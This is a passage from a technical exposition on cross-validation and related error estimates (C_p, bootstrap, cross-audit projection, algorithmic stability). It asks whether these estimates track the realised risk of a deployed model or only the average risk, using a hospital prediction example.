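With n = 100, p = 20 and σ² = 1, it comes to 0.0081. Bates and colleagues simulated this case with ten-fold cross-validation, drawing 2,000 sets of responses for each of several feature matrices. The cross-validation estimate had a larger mean squared error for the realised risk than for either Err_X or the average risk, with values roughly between 0.045 and 0.060. A plot of 2,000 estimates against the realised risks, for one fixed feature matrix, shows that the estimates vary far more than the risks. The correlation between them in this setting was below 1 per cent.

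An extra 0.008 raises a mean squared error of about 0.05 by about a sixth, and the typical size of the error by about 8 per cent. So although the estimate carries no information about whether the particular model's risk is above or below average, this makes it only modestly less accurate in this example. Most of the error is noise in the estimate itself, which would be present whether the hospital wanted to know the average risk or the realised risk.

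### Orders of magnitude when features grow with cases

Independence given the features leaves open a possible way for the estimate to follow the realised risk. Both depend on the features, so across hospitals with different patients they might still move together. Theorem 2 closes off this route for large samples. It splits the variance of the realised risk into a part due to the responses and a part due to the features:

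var(R(f̂_n)) = E[var(R(f̂_n) | X)] + var(Err_X).

The theorem assumes Gaussian features, a correct linear model and the proportional regime, in which n and p grow together while n/p approaches a constant above 1. The part due to the responses is then of order 1/n, and the part due to the features is only of order 1/n².

The difference arises because the realised risk exceeds σ² by a weighted sum of p squared noise terms, with weights that depend on the features and are each of order 1/n. With the features fixed, the p terms are independent and each has variance of order 1/n², so the sum has variance of order 1/n. The features affect Err_X only through the sum of the weights, which hardly varies between draws of a large random feature matrix.

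The exact formulas in the paper's appendix make the comparison simple. The part due to the features equals the part due to the responses divided by n − p − 1. It follows that the correlation between Err_X and the realised risk is exactly 1/√(n − p). No linearly invariant estimate can have a stronger correlation with the realised risk than this, since the features are all that connects them. With five cases per feature and σ² = 1, the numbers are as follows:

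| Cases n | Features p | Standard deviation of realised risk due to responses | Standard deviation due to features | Largest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.044 | 0.0025 | 0.06 |
| 1,600 | 320 | 0.022 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

Each fourfold increase in the data halves the third column and divides the fourth by four. The correlation between the realised risk and any linearly invariant estimate goes to zero in the limit (Corollary 2). Bates and colleagues simulated the distances between these quantities and plotted them on logarithmic axes. The gap between Err_X and the average risk fell with a slope of −1.01, and the gap between the realised and average risks fell with a slope of −0.50, almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

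By Corollary 3, R̂ has a larger mean squared error as an estimate of the realised risk than as an estimate of the average risk, and the difference is of order at least 1/n. Its mean squared errors for Err_X and the average risk differ by less than that order, so Err_X is practically the same target for cross-validation as the average risk.

Since R̂ and the realised risk are nearly uncorrelated, the error of the estimate splits into a squared bias and two variances:

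E[(R̂ − R(f̂_n))²] ≈ (E[R̂] − μ_n)² + var(R̂) + var(R(f̂_n)).

The squared bias comes from training on fewer cases, and the variance of R̂ is the noise in the estimate. These two terms make up the whole error when the target is the average risk. When the target is the realised risk of one particular model, the error also includes the variance of the realised risk. For the average of ten stays with σ² = 1, this split is exact because ȳ and the leave-one-out estimate are independent. The squared bias is 0.0001, the variance of the estimate is 0.274 and the variance of the realised risk is 0.020.

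Large-sample theory usually lets n grow with p fixed. Bates and colleagues chose the proportional regime instead because fixing p hides the effect. The two parts of the variance are then of order 1/n² and 1/n³. The correlation still vanishes, but the standard error of the cross-validation estimate is of order 1/√n, which soon becomes much larger than any difference between the realised and average risks.

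Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, considers methods whose root-mean-squared excess error, relative to the best possible predictions, shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) but more slowly than n^(−1/2). For all of these methods, the cross-validation estimate is to leading order the average squared noise in the sample, so it carries little information about any particular fitted model. The noise variance, if known, would be closer to the fitted model's risk than the cross-validation estimate is. Wager illustrates this with gradient boosting and regression forests, which both combine many decision trees, on simulated data sets of 1,600 cases. The forests predicted noticeably better, yet the two methods' cross-validation scores had almost indistinguishable distributions. Subtracting one score from the other on the same data did reveal the better method, because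 the shared noise cancels.

### Mallows's C_p and in-sample error

Cross-validation is not the only estimate that depends on the responses through the residuals alone. In 1973 Colin Mallows proposed a criterion that trains no extra models. It takes the training error and adds the expected optimism of least squares:

C_p = RSS/n + 2pσ²/n,

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. In practice σ² is unknown, and the analyst replaces it with the estimate σ̂² = RSS/(n − p). The criterion is then a multiple of RSS, so it is linearly invariant and the theorems above apply to it. In fact a stronger statement holds for C_p than for cross-validation when the linear model is correct. The distribution of RSS does not depend on the features at all, which makes C_p independent of the realised risk even without holding the features fixed.

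Unlike cross-validation, C_p also targets the in-sample error. For the hospital, this would be the error in predicting new outcomes for patients whose features match those of its past patients one for one. Rosset and Tibshirani argue that in-sample error is the wrong target for most prediction problems, because future cases have new features as well as new outcomes.

For a correct linear model the in-sample error, averaged over the responses, is σ²(1 + p/n). With Gaussian features the average risk exceeds this by

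(σ²p/n) · (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

With 100 cases, 20 features and σ² = 1, the in-sample error is 1.20 and the average risk is 1.253. With 60 features, the gap widens, and the values are 1.60 and 2.54. The gap arises because least squares fits best in the directions in which the training features vary most, and new cases will not always lie in those directions. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares the in-sample error is, on average, never larger than the risk on new cases, whatever the distribution of the features and whether or not the true relation is linear.

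For one particular set of features the order can reverse. Bates and colleagues give the relation as

Err_X = in-sample error + (σ²/n)(tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) − p),

with Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. The last term is negative if the hospital's patients happen to form an especially informative sample. The hospital cannot use the formula to correct its estimate, though, because it doesn't usually know the population covariance Σ.

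Rosset and Tibshirani propose adding the average gap to C_p to obtain an estimate of the risk on new cases, which they call RC_p. With σ̂² in place of σ², it simplifies to

σ̂² (1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

This is the formula for the average risk with an estimate of the noise variance plugged in, so it contains nothing about the particular coefficients. Under the Gaussian linear model, it is unbiased and exactly independent of the realised risk, which makes its errors easy to compute. With n = 100, p = 20 and σ² = 1, its mean squared error is 0.039 for the average risk and 0.047 for the realised risk. The difference of 0.008 is again the variance of the realised risk. In simulations with 100 cases, Rosset and Tibshirani found that this version did slightly better than leave-one-out in nearly every setting, including some where the true relation was not linear.

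### Bootstrap estimates

The bootstrap replaces the folds with random resamples. The analyst draws n cases with replacement from the n in the data set and trains a model on them. Some cases appear several times in the resample, and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. The analyst repeats this many times, and the out-of-bag estimate is the average loss on the cases that each resample left out. It tends to be too high because each model sees fewer distinct cases than the full data set contains. Bradley Efron's .632 estimate offsets this by adding 0.632 times the out-of-bag error to 0.368 times the training error.

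Both estimates are linearly invariant, for the same reason as cross-validation. Adding x_iᵀκ to each response adds κ to the coefficients fitted on every resample, so the difference between outcome and prediction stays the same for every case, whether or not it was in the resample. Bates and colleagues expect linear invariance of most other estimates based on resampling, and note that it holds for nested cross-validation, which they designed to produce better confidence intervals. Using more folds, more resamples or a different weighting can make such an estimate less noisy or less biased, but with least squares it cannot make the estimate follow the realised risk, because every term in the average is a function of the same residuals.

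## How far the result extends beyond least squares

The independence theorem for least squares depends on an exact cancellation, and most predictors used in practice don't meet its conditions. For example, a hospital predicting readmission has yes-or-no outcomes, and it will often shrink the model's coefficients and choose a threshold for flagging patients. Each of these departures can make the cross-validation score informative about the realised risk, but usually only very slightly, and sometimes a lower estimated risk goes with a higher realised risk.

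### Which assumption matters

The length-of-stay predictor shows what happens when only the Gaussian assumption fails. The hospital still quotes the average ȳ of n past stays, so the leave-one-out estimate is still a multiple of the sample variance s², and adding a constant to every stay still leaves it unchanged. But for any distribution with a finite fourth moment,

cov(s², (ȳ − m)²) = κσ⁴/n²,

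where κ is the excess kurtosis. This is zero for a Gaussian distribution, positive for many distributions with heavier tails and negative for many flatter ones. The correlation between the leave-one-out estimate and the realised risk follows:

| Distribution of outcomes | κ | Correlation, n = 10 | Correlation, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 6 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
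| Fair coin (0 or 1) | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Real lengths of stay look more exponential than Gaussian. A sample that happens to include several very long stays has a high score and an average that is much too high, so a bad score is now some evidence that this particular average is wrong. The relationship between the score and the average's error weakens as the sample grows, roughly as 1/√n.

In the last row of the table, the worse predictor gets the lower leave-one-out estimate, and this happens at every sample size. Suppose that half of all patients return, and that the hospital uses the share of returns in its sample as each patient's probability of returning. The estimate is highest when the sample splits evenly, which is also when the predicted probability is exactly right. If 50 of 100 patients returned, the estimate is 0.255 and the realised risk is 0.25. If 60 returned, the estimate is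 0.245 and the realised risk is 0.26. Linear invariance holds in all four rows, so it does not guarantee independence without Gaussian noise.

Shrinkage breaks the invariance itself. Let the stays be Gaussian again, with σ² = 1, and suppose a hospital with ten stays predicts the midpoint between its own average and a published national figure g. Its leave-one-out miss for stay i is

(19/18)(y_i − ȳ) + ½(ȳ − g).

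The second term contains ȳ, so the score now depends on the value of the average. If the national figure g equals this hospital's true mean, an average far from g raises both the score and the realised risk, and their correlation is 0.07. If the hospital's true mean is 0.6 days above g, the correlation is −0.16. An average that comes out too high then lowers the realised risk by bringing the shrunken prediction closer to the true mean, but it raises the score because it is further from g.

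### Early reports of weak correlation

Statisticians saw the pattern in simulations long before anyone proved it for least squares. Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, cites simulations by Bradley Efron in 1983, and by Efron and Robert Tibshirani in 1997, in which the cross-validation estimate was very weakly correlated with the realised error rate. In a 1995 mathematical analysis, Ping Zhang concluded that one should not use cross-validation to estimate the error rate of a classification rule given a particular training set. In their 2009 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman guessed that the point also applies to other estimates of realised risk.

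Yousef adds an identity that shows how much correlation would be enough. Write S for the realised performance, Ŝ for its estimate, σ_S and σ_Ŝ for their standard deviations, and ρ for the correlation between them. Then

E[(Ŝ − S)²] = E[(Ŝ − E[S])²] + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Sσ_Ŝ.

The estimate is closer to the realised value than to the average exactly when the correlation ρ exceeds σ_S/(2σ_Ŝ). For least squares with 100 cases and 20 features, this threshold is about 0.2 and the correlation is below 0.01, so the estimate is closer to the average. For the mean of ten exponentially distributed stays, the threshold is 0.08 and the correlation is 0.41, so the estimate is closer to the realised value.

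Yousef's own simulation used two Gaussian classes with five features. It measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For each of ten experiments, Yousef drew 1,000 training sets and tested each classifier on 1,000 fresh cases per class. The correlation between estimated and realised AUC averaged 0.29, and the ratio σ_S/σ_Ŝ averaged 0.41.

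The results support a weaker conclusion than Yousef's claim that such estimators make it almost impossible to estimate the performance of the particular classifier. Since 0.29 exceeds half of 0.41, the estimates were on average slightly closer to the realised AUC than to the average AUC. The two mean squared errors differed by about 7 per cent of the estimator's variance, which fits the abstract's statement that cross-validation estimates both "almost with the same accuracy".

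*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) evaluates a model from a single split of the data by combining its hold-out score with repeated cross-validation, which estimates the average risk that the model's own risk is probably near. Knowing this average can improve a noisy hold-out score even if the cross-validation score doesn't vary with the individual model's risk at all. The paper's description of ordinary cross-validation scores as "still informative" about one specific model therefore need not contradict the weak correlation.

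### Simulations with other models

Bates and colleagues have no theorem for logistic regression, so they simulated it. They drew independent Gaussian features and binary outcomes from a logistic model in which the best classifier has an error rate of 22.5 per cent. They fitted the model without shrinkage, estimated its zero–one risk by ten-fold cross-validation, and varied the numbers of cases and features. The correlation between the estimate and the realised risk was small, but larger than for least squares. The estimate was still slightly closer to the average risk, as measured by mean absolute error. With 100 cases and 20 features, nominal 90 per cent intervals around the estimate missed the realised risk in 14 per cent of runs and the average risk in 12 per cent.

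Bates and colleagues also tried ridge regression on simulated data from a linear model with 20 Gaussian features. The correlation between the cross-validation estimate and realised risk stayed small under light shrinkage and rose to as much as 15 per cent under heavier shrinkage. A correlation that size accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in realised risk. They suggest that a regularised model overfits less, so cross-validation has "fresher data" to test it on. They leave a proper explanation to future work.

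The shrunken average suggests a more direct explanation, that the score now includes a term that depends on the fitted coefficients. It also suggests caution about the 15 per cent. Bates and colleagues reused the set-up of their least-squares simulation, where they could set all the true coefficients to zero because the choice makes no difference for least squares, but it does for ridge regression. If they kept the zeros, they simulated the equivalent of a national figure that is exactly right. With other coefficients, the correlation could be weaker or even negative.

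Their experiments with sparse logistic regression also hint that regularisation matters. With 1,000 features, four of which affected the outcome, the ordinary cross-validation intervals missed the realised risk slightly less often than the average risk in all three settings (28 against 30 per cent, 21 against 22, and 30 against 31). These differences are barely larger than the simulation error, but they go in the opposite direction to the least-squares result.

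An estimate can converge to the realised risk even when its correlation with that risk is low, because the realised risk can itself approach a fixed value. This happens for ridge regression in some large-sample settings. A low correlation also doesn't rule out intervals for the realised risk, which *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) computes for log loss. On repeated samples of 100 cases from the Pima diabetes data, their median width was 0.191, against 0.173 for ordinary ten-fold intervals. With 200 cases, the median widths were 0.122 and 0.115.

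A simulation by Robinson, Glen and Lee (2020) shows more clearly how large the errors can be in practice. It appears in *Validating the validation*, their reanalysis of a large study that compared methods for predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds. They generated two high-dimensional Gaussian classes, spaced so that a linear support vector machine would reach an AUC of 0.75. In each of 1,000 runs they trained the classifier on 300 cases, measured its AUC on 10,000 fresh cases, and compared this with a three-fold cross-validation estimate from the original 300. The estimate was frequently off by more than 0.05. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in only 79.7 per cent of runs. Robinson and colleagues attribute this low coverage to the overlap between the folds' training data.

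Most of this error may have causes other than weak tracking. Even testing one fixed classifier with an AUC of 0.75 on 300 fresh cases, half from each class, would give a standard error of about 0.028 by the usual approximation, so errors above 0.05 would occur about once in thirteen runs. Three-fold cross-validation also trains each model on only 200 cases.

### Classifiers that minimise weighted misclassification

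For the linear classifiers that Huang studied, the training error can track the realised error rate within one class better than cross-validation does. These classifiers minimise a weighted sum of the false-alarm rate, with weight ω, and the miss rate, with weight 1 − ω. Huang's examples use ω = 0.25, so a given rise in the miss rate adds three times as much to the sum as the same rise in the false-alarm rate.

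The simplest example has one feature, which is Gaussian with variance 1 and has mean 0 in healthy people and mean 1 in patients. The classifier only has to choose a threshold. A small error in that choice has these effects:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 (the best) | 72.5% | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| −0.40 | 65.5% | 8.1% | 22.4% |

The total barely changes, but the false-alarm rate falls by seven points. Two hospitals with almost equally good classifiers can therefore have quite different false-alarm rates.

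Thresholds chosen in this way vary a lot from sample to sample. Moving the threshold a distance δ from its best position raises the true total risk in proportion to δ². The move changes the classification of only the training cases between the two positions, of which there are about nδ. Chance variation in those cases changes the training error by about √(nδ)/n, or √(δ/n). The chosen threshold can be off by about the distance at which the rise in true risk matches this chance variation. Setting δ² = √(δ/n) gives δ = n^(−1/3). The false-alarm and miss rates change in proportion to δ, so they vary between samples by order n^(−1/3), while the total risk varies only by order n^(−2/3).

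Each fold model's threshold differs from the deployed one. For the length-of-stay predictor, the K fold models' predictions average to exactly the deployed prediction, so their differences from it cancel. The differences between thresholds don't cancel, because the minimiser of a training error is not a linear function of the data. This leaves the n^(−1/3) gap between the fold models' average false-alarm rate and the deployed classifier's, and the gap carries over to the cross-validation estimate.

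The training error uses the deployed threshold. As an estimate of the realised error rate for a single class, it is off by sampling noise of order n^(−1/2) and optimism of order n^(−2/3). Both shrink faster than the variation in the realised rate, so in large samples the training error follows almost all of that variation.

This is possible because the hospital can see where its threshold fell among its own patients. If the threshold is unusually low, an unusually large share of healthy training patients lie above it. In least squares, the hospital has no comparable way to see how far its coefficients are from the true ones.

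### Cross-audit projection

Huang's correction of the training error, called cross-audit projection, has two steps.

1. The cross-audit step trains K fold models, as in cross-validation. It computes each model's error both on its own training records and on the held-out fold. The average difference estimates the optimism at a training size of n(K−1)/K cases.
2. The projection step shrinks that difference to allow for the larger full sample, and adds it to the training error of the deployed classifier.

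Write T for the deployed classifier's training error in one class, T̄_K for the fold models' average training error in that class, and CV for the cross-validation estimate. The corrected estimate is

T + ((K − 1)/K)^(2/3) (CV − T̄_K).

The exponent 2/3 matches the rate at which the optimism shrinks. Huang applies the formula to each class separately and then takes the weighted sum. (The simulations apply it on a transformed scale that keeps the estimates between 0 and 1.)

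If the exponent is 1 instead, the formula is algebraically the same as Burman's correction, because the fold models' average loss on the full data set is CV/K + T̄_K(K − 1)/K. With ten folds, the two versions multiply the difference by 0.93 and 0.90, so the choice hardly matters. The factors differ more with two folds, at 0.63 and 0.50. Huang's main simulations used two folds, repeated over 16 random splits.

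One of those simulations imitates a cancer with two subtypes that each raise the values of different features. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of estimates of the deployed classifier's false-alarm rate over 1,000 data sets with three features. The bootstrap column shows results for a correction for optimism that Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1996.

| Cases per class | Training error | Ten-fold cross-validation | Bootstrap correction | Cross-audit projection |
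|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The training error was more accurate than cross-validation in every row, despite its bias. On average it was too low by 3.3 points at 100 cases per class and by 1.2 points at 500, while cross-validation and cross-audit projection had a bias of at most 0.3 points. Averaging ten-fold cross-validation over 16 random partitions didn't help much. At 500 cases per class, it reduced the error only from 2.8 to 2.6 points.

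Cross-audit projection is hardly more accurate than the older bootstrap correction here. Its advantage is mainly lower bias, since the bootstrap estimate was still 1.0 point too low at 100 cases per class and 0.4 points too low at 500.

The usual ranking held for the miss rate. Cross-validation was off by 3.1 points at 100 cases per class and 1.4 at 500, while the training error was off by 4.3 and 1.6. The weights explain the difference between the two classes. A small shift from the best threshold changes the false-alarm rate three times as much as the miss rate, so variation in the fold models' thresholds adds more error to the false-alarm estimate. The ranking for false alarms also depends on the number of features. When Huang added three useless features, the training error became so optimistic that it beat cross-validation for false alarms only at 300 or more cases per class.

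A hospital is more likely to combine its features by logistic regression and then choose only the threshold by weighted misclassification. The contrast was sharper for this method. In the same scenario with 500 cases per class, the cross-validation estimate of the false-alarm rate was off by 3.1 points on average, while the training error was off by 1.9.

Huang also checked directly how well the estimates track the realised risk in the one-feature example, with 100 cases per class. The estimates from cross-audit projection were strongly correlated with the realised false-alarm and miss rates, but only weakly with the realised total risk, as with earlier estimators.

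### Breast cancer data and the limits of the theory

Huang applied the method to blood measurements from 64 women with breast cancer and 52 healthy volunteers, using glucose, resistin, age and body mass index. For the classifier that minimises weighted misclassification directly, the estimates were:

| Estimate | False alarms | Missed cancers | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 50.0% | 3.1% | 14.8% |
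| Ten-fold cross-validation | 55.8% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Cross-audit projection | 61.2% | 8.5% | 21.7% |

The alternative classifier, built on logistic regression, had a total of 21.4 per cent by cross-validation and 22.3 per cent by cross-audit projection, so the two methods give opposite rankings of the classifiers. Huang takes the projected estimates and upper bounds on the risks to suggest that the direct classifier is better. But the projected totals differ by only 0.6 percentage points, less than the effect of one more missed cancer among the 64. The example illustrates the method, but confirming its result would require an independent test set.

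The theory assumes a fixed number of features and folds, a unique best classifier and smoothly distributed data. It also assumes that the algorithm comes very close to minimising a jagged training error, which is computationally hard. With six features and 100 cases per class, Huang's nominal 95 per cent upper bounds on the total risk held in only 87 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 92 to 95 per cent with three features.

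The projection step also requires the rate at which the optimism shrinks. This rate is n^(−2/3) for these classifiers and 1/n for many classical models, but for many modern algorithms nobody knows it, and Huang doubts that one can estimate it reliably from the data. As a compromise, Huang proposes an exponent of 1/2 with ten folds. If the optimism shrinks no faster than 1/n, the remaining bias should be at most about 5 per cent of the training error's bias.

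Weak tracking of the realised risk therefore occurs for particular combinations of estimate, model and population, and the least-squares theorem does not show that good tracking is impossible in general. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, also analyse the accuracy of cross-validation for an algorithm and a distribution together. For algorithms that minimise training error, they prove that the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation on the least favourable distribution is at least of order √K/n, whereas n fresh validation cases would give an error of order 1/n. Whether an estimate tracks the realised risk depends on what varies between fitted models and whether the analyst can see that variation in the training data.

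## When average and realised risk coincide

An estimate that cannot track the realised risk R(f̂_n) may still be close to it, provided that the realised risk hardly varies from one training set to another. That is the best defence of reading a cross-validation score as the error rate of the deployed model, but it tends to run three claims together:

- Concentration: for almost every training set, R(f̂_n) is close to its average μ_n.
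- Consistency: as n grows, the cross-validation estimate converges to R(f̂_n), or to μ_n.
- A negligible gap: the difference between R(f̂_n) and μ_n is small compared with the noise in the estimate.

Consistency for one of the two risks doesn't imply consistency for the other, and concentration doesn't imply a negligible gap.

### Two rules that count outcomes

Suppose half of all patients return. Feature A matches the outcome for 90 per cent of patients, whether or not they return, and feature B is a coin toss. A parity rule counts the returning patients in its training set, then predicts from A if the count is even and from B if it is odd. Its realised risk is therefore 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and its average risk is 0.3 at every sample size.

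The hospital cannot use leave-one-out cross-validation to find out which of the two it has. Omitting a patient changes the parity of the count only if that patient returned, so about half the patients get a prediction from A and half from B, whichever feature the deployed rule uses. With 1,000 records the estimate is about 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.014. It is consistent for the average risk but always differs from the realised risk by about 0.2. A test set of 100 patients would almost certainly reveal this error.

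Ten-fold cross-validation is consistent for neither the average risk nor the realised risk. Each fold model is equally likely to use A or B, so the fold-model risk varies around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.06, however many records the hospital has.

If the rule instead uses A when more than half of its training patients returned and B otherwise, the realised risk is still 0.1 or 0.5, and the average is still about 0.3. But omitting one patient now changes the choice between A and B only if the sample is almost exactly balanced, which becomes rarer as n grows. The leave-one-out estimate therefore converges to 0.1 when the deployed rule uses A and to 0.5 when it uses B, so it is consistent for the realised risk but not for the average.

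The realised risk does not concentrate for either rule. The rules differ in how often a single patient changes the model, which is what definitions of algorithmic stability measure.

### Forms of stability

All the definitions measure how much something else changes when we remove one training case or replace it with a fresh draw.

| Form of stability | What must change little | In what sense |
|---|---|---|
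| Uniform | The loss on a new case | For every training set and every new case |
| Hypothesis, or L₁ | The loss on a new case | On average |
| Mean-square, or L₂ | The loss on a new case | In mean square |
| Loss | The loss on a new case, minus the model's own risk | In mean square |
| Risk | The realised risk | In mean square |

The names are not standard. For example, Nachum and colleagues use "loss stability" for the average absolute change in the realised risk. Removing a case is also not quite equivalent to replacing one. Lei gives the example of a procedure that returns the sample average when n is even and the average plus one when n is odd. Replacing a case hardly changes the result, but removing one shifts it by about 1.

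Uniform stability is the most demanding form and is useless for error rates. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2017), in *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation*, point out that no nontrivial classifier is uniformly stable under zero–one loss with a bound below 1. The loss on a given patient can only stay the same or change by 1, so a smaller bound would mean that no training case ever changes any prediction. The averaged forms avoid this problem because they depend on the population and can give little weight to rare training sets.

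The realised risk is often much more stable than the loss. When the hospital predicts length of stay by the average ȳ of n past stays, replacing one stay changes both ȳ and the loss on a typical new patient by order 1/n. The realised risk, σ² + (ȳ − m)², changes only by order n^(−3/2), as Lei notes for Gaussian data. This is because ȳ is usually within about 1/√n of m, where the slope of the risk curve is also at most of order 1/√n.

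### Concentration from the Efron–Stein inequality

Write h for the realised risk as a function of the n training cases, and h^(i) for its value after a fresh draw replaces case i. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of h by the effects of these replacements:

Var(h) ≤ ½ Σ E[(h − h^(i))²].

This can be shown by revealing the training cases one at a time and updating the expected value of h after each. The updates are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of h. The update at case i is the difference between h and its expected value given all the other cases, averaged over the cases not yet revealed. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so the variance of the update is no larger than the expected variance of h when only case i is random and the others are fixed. With the others fixed, h and h^(i) are independent draws from the same distribution, so that variance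 is half their expected squared difference.

If replacing one case changes the realised risk by at most β, each expectation in the sum is at most β², so

Var(R(f̂_n)) ≤ nβ²/2.

A root-mean-square change of β is enough for this. When β = 1/n, the standard deviation is at most 1/√(2n), which goes to zero as n grows, so risk stability of order 1/n implies concentration. With n = 1,000, the variance is at most 0.0005 and the standard deviation at most about 0.022.

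It doesn't prove that the gap is negligible. If a classifier misclassifies 20 per cent of patients, its error rate on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of 0.013. That is of the same order as 0.022, and both shrink like 1/√n, so collecting more data does not change their ratio. Only a β that shrinks faster than 1/n guarantees that the standard error eventually becomes much larger than the gap.

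The average of past stays meets this condition. With 25 stays and σ = 4 days, the realised risk has a standard deviation of 0.9, against 4.8 for the leave-one-out estimate. With 2,500 stays, the standard deviations are 0.009 and 0.45, so the typical gap between realised and average risk falls from about a fifth of the estimate's noise to a fiftieth.

A shrunken predictor can fail this condition. Suppose σ = 1 and the hospital predicts the midpoint between its own average and a national figure that is one day too high for its patients. As n grows, the prediction approaches a value half a day above the true mean, where the risk curve slopes, so small changes in ȳ produce proportional changes in the realised risk. The realised risk has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, and the cross-validation estimate has one of about 1.5/√n. The typical gap between realised and average risk is therefore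 about a third of the estimate's noise at any sample size.

Lei's general explanation is that an algorithm that approximately minimises the risk ends up where the derivative of the risk is close to zero, so its risk is much more stable than its loss. A penalty, or training on one loss and scoring on another, can move the fitted model away from that point. The argument can also fail when there are many features. In the proportional regime, where the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size n, even ordinary least squares has a realised risk that varies by order 1/√n.

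### Results on consistency

Between a cross-validation score and the risk of the deployed model there are four approximations, which Lei sets out as a chain:

estimate ≈ R̄_K ≈ μ_{n(K−1)/K} ≈ μ_n ≈ R(f̂_n).

The cross-validation estimate differs from the fold-model risk R̄_K because the test cases are a sample. R̄_K is close to its average when it concentrates around it, and the same holds for the realised risk and its average, μ_n. For these two averages to be close, the average risk must change little between the two training sizes. Suitable stability conditions can justify each of these steps, but different steps need different conditions.

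Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved the best-known result in 2002, for leave-one-out. In Lei's version, suppose the algorithm ignores the order of the cases, the loss is at most B, and the algorithm has hypothesis stability ε, so that the absolute change in the loss on a new case when one training case is removed averages at most ε. Then

E[(leave-one-out estimate − R(f̂_n))²] ≤ B²/n + 6Bε.

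The proof does not require a limit on model complexity. It expands the square and then swaps the roles of training and test cases, which have the same distribution, until only differences between models trained on nearly identical data remain.

The estimate is therefore consistent for the realised risk whenever ε goes to zero, however slowly. This condition holds for the rule that switches features according to the majority outcome, where ε is of order 1/√n, but not for the parity rule, where ε stays at 0.25. The bound is a weak guarantee for a given sample. With zero–one loss, 1,000 records and ε = 1/n, it shows only that the root-mean-square error is at most 0.084, or about eight percentage points. Bounds on the probability of a large error require stronger conditions. Lei's bound is for the average risk and needs a uniform stability parameter that shrinks faster than 1/√n, which again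 rules out zero–one loss.

None of this automatically carries over to ten folds, because removing a tenth of the data is not a small change. Aghbalou and colleagues used regularised regression to show that the error of K-fold cross-validation need not vanish under uniform stability of order 1/n. They also built a counterexample from stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step fitting method used for most neural networks.

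In the classical setting, where the number of features is fixed and n grows, the whole chain usually holds for any number of folds. If the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst uses for scoring, the realised risk varies only by order 1/n, the same order as the sample-size bias, and the distinction between the two risks hardly matters when reading a score.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can remain consistent when the number of features grows with n. Pratik Patil and colleagues proved in 2021 that for ridge regression in the proportional regime, where the number of features grows in proportion to n, it converges to the realised risk uniformly over a range of penalties, so an analyst can also use it to choose the penalty. Ten-fold cross-validation is generally not consistent in this regime, because the bias from training on only 90% of the data does not vanish. Even when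 an estimate is consistent, its gap from the realised risk may not be negligible, since both can vary around their shared limit by order 1/√n.

### Central limit theorems with different centres

Comparing the gap with the noise requires knowing how the estimate is distributed around its target. Two groups derived such distributions in 2020, for different targets.

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, centre their theorem on the fold-model risk:

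√n (estimate − R̄_K)/σ → N(0, 1).

Here σ² is the variance among patients of the loss that each would incur on average over training sets. Subtracting from each held-out loss the risk of the model that made the prediction leaves a remainder that depends mainly on the patient, so the estimate is nearly R̄_K plus an average of n independent terms. Two patients in different folds each help to train the model that scores the other, which correlates their remainders, but this correlation comes from a product of two small effects. If the mean-square loss stability shrinks faster than σ²/n, the sum over all pairs of patients is negligible.

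That condition is mild. It holds for many methods that look unstable, including the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose training error is zero, and it allows any number of folds. When the number of folds is fixed, Bayle and colleagues require an even weaker condition. The theorem can be this general because variation in the fold models' risks shifts the centre and the estimate together, so it doesn't count as error.

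Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, prove a theorem of that kind too, under stricter conditions, but put more weight on one centred on the average risk μ_{n(K−1)/K}. Variation among training sets now counts as error, and the variance has three parts:

σ_cv² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρ.

The first part, σ₁², is the variance of a fixed model's loss across patients, and σ₂² is n times the variance of the realised risk. The covariance ρ is positive if patients who are hard to predict also tend to make the model worse when it trains on them. The theorem requires that replacing one case change the realised risk by no more than order 1/n. It also has a second-order condition, which limits how much replacing a second case can change the effect of replacing the first.

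The preferred target differs between the two papers that state one. Austern and Zhou consider the average risk "of much broader interest" than the fold-model risk. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári bound the distance to the realised risk of the deployed model. They find it "somewhat impractical" to study deviations from an average that can differ markedly from the actual risk on a particular data set. The second view seems right for the hospital about to use its classifier, although the fold-model risk is not the hospital's target either.

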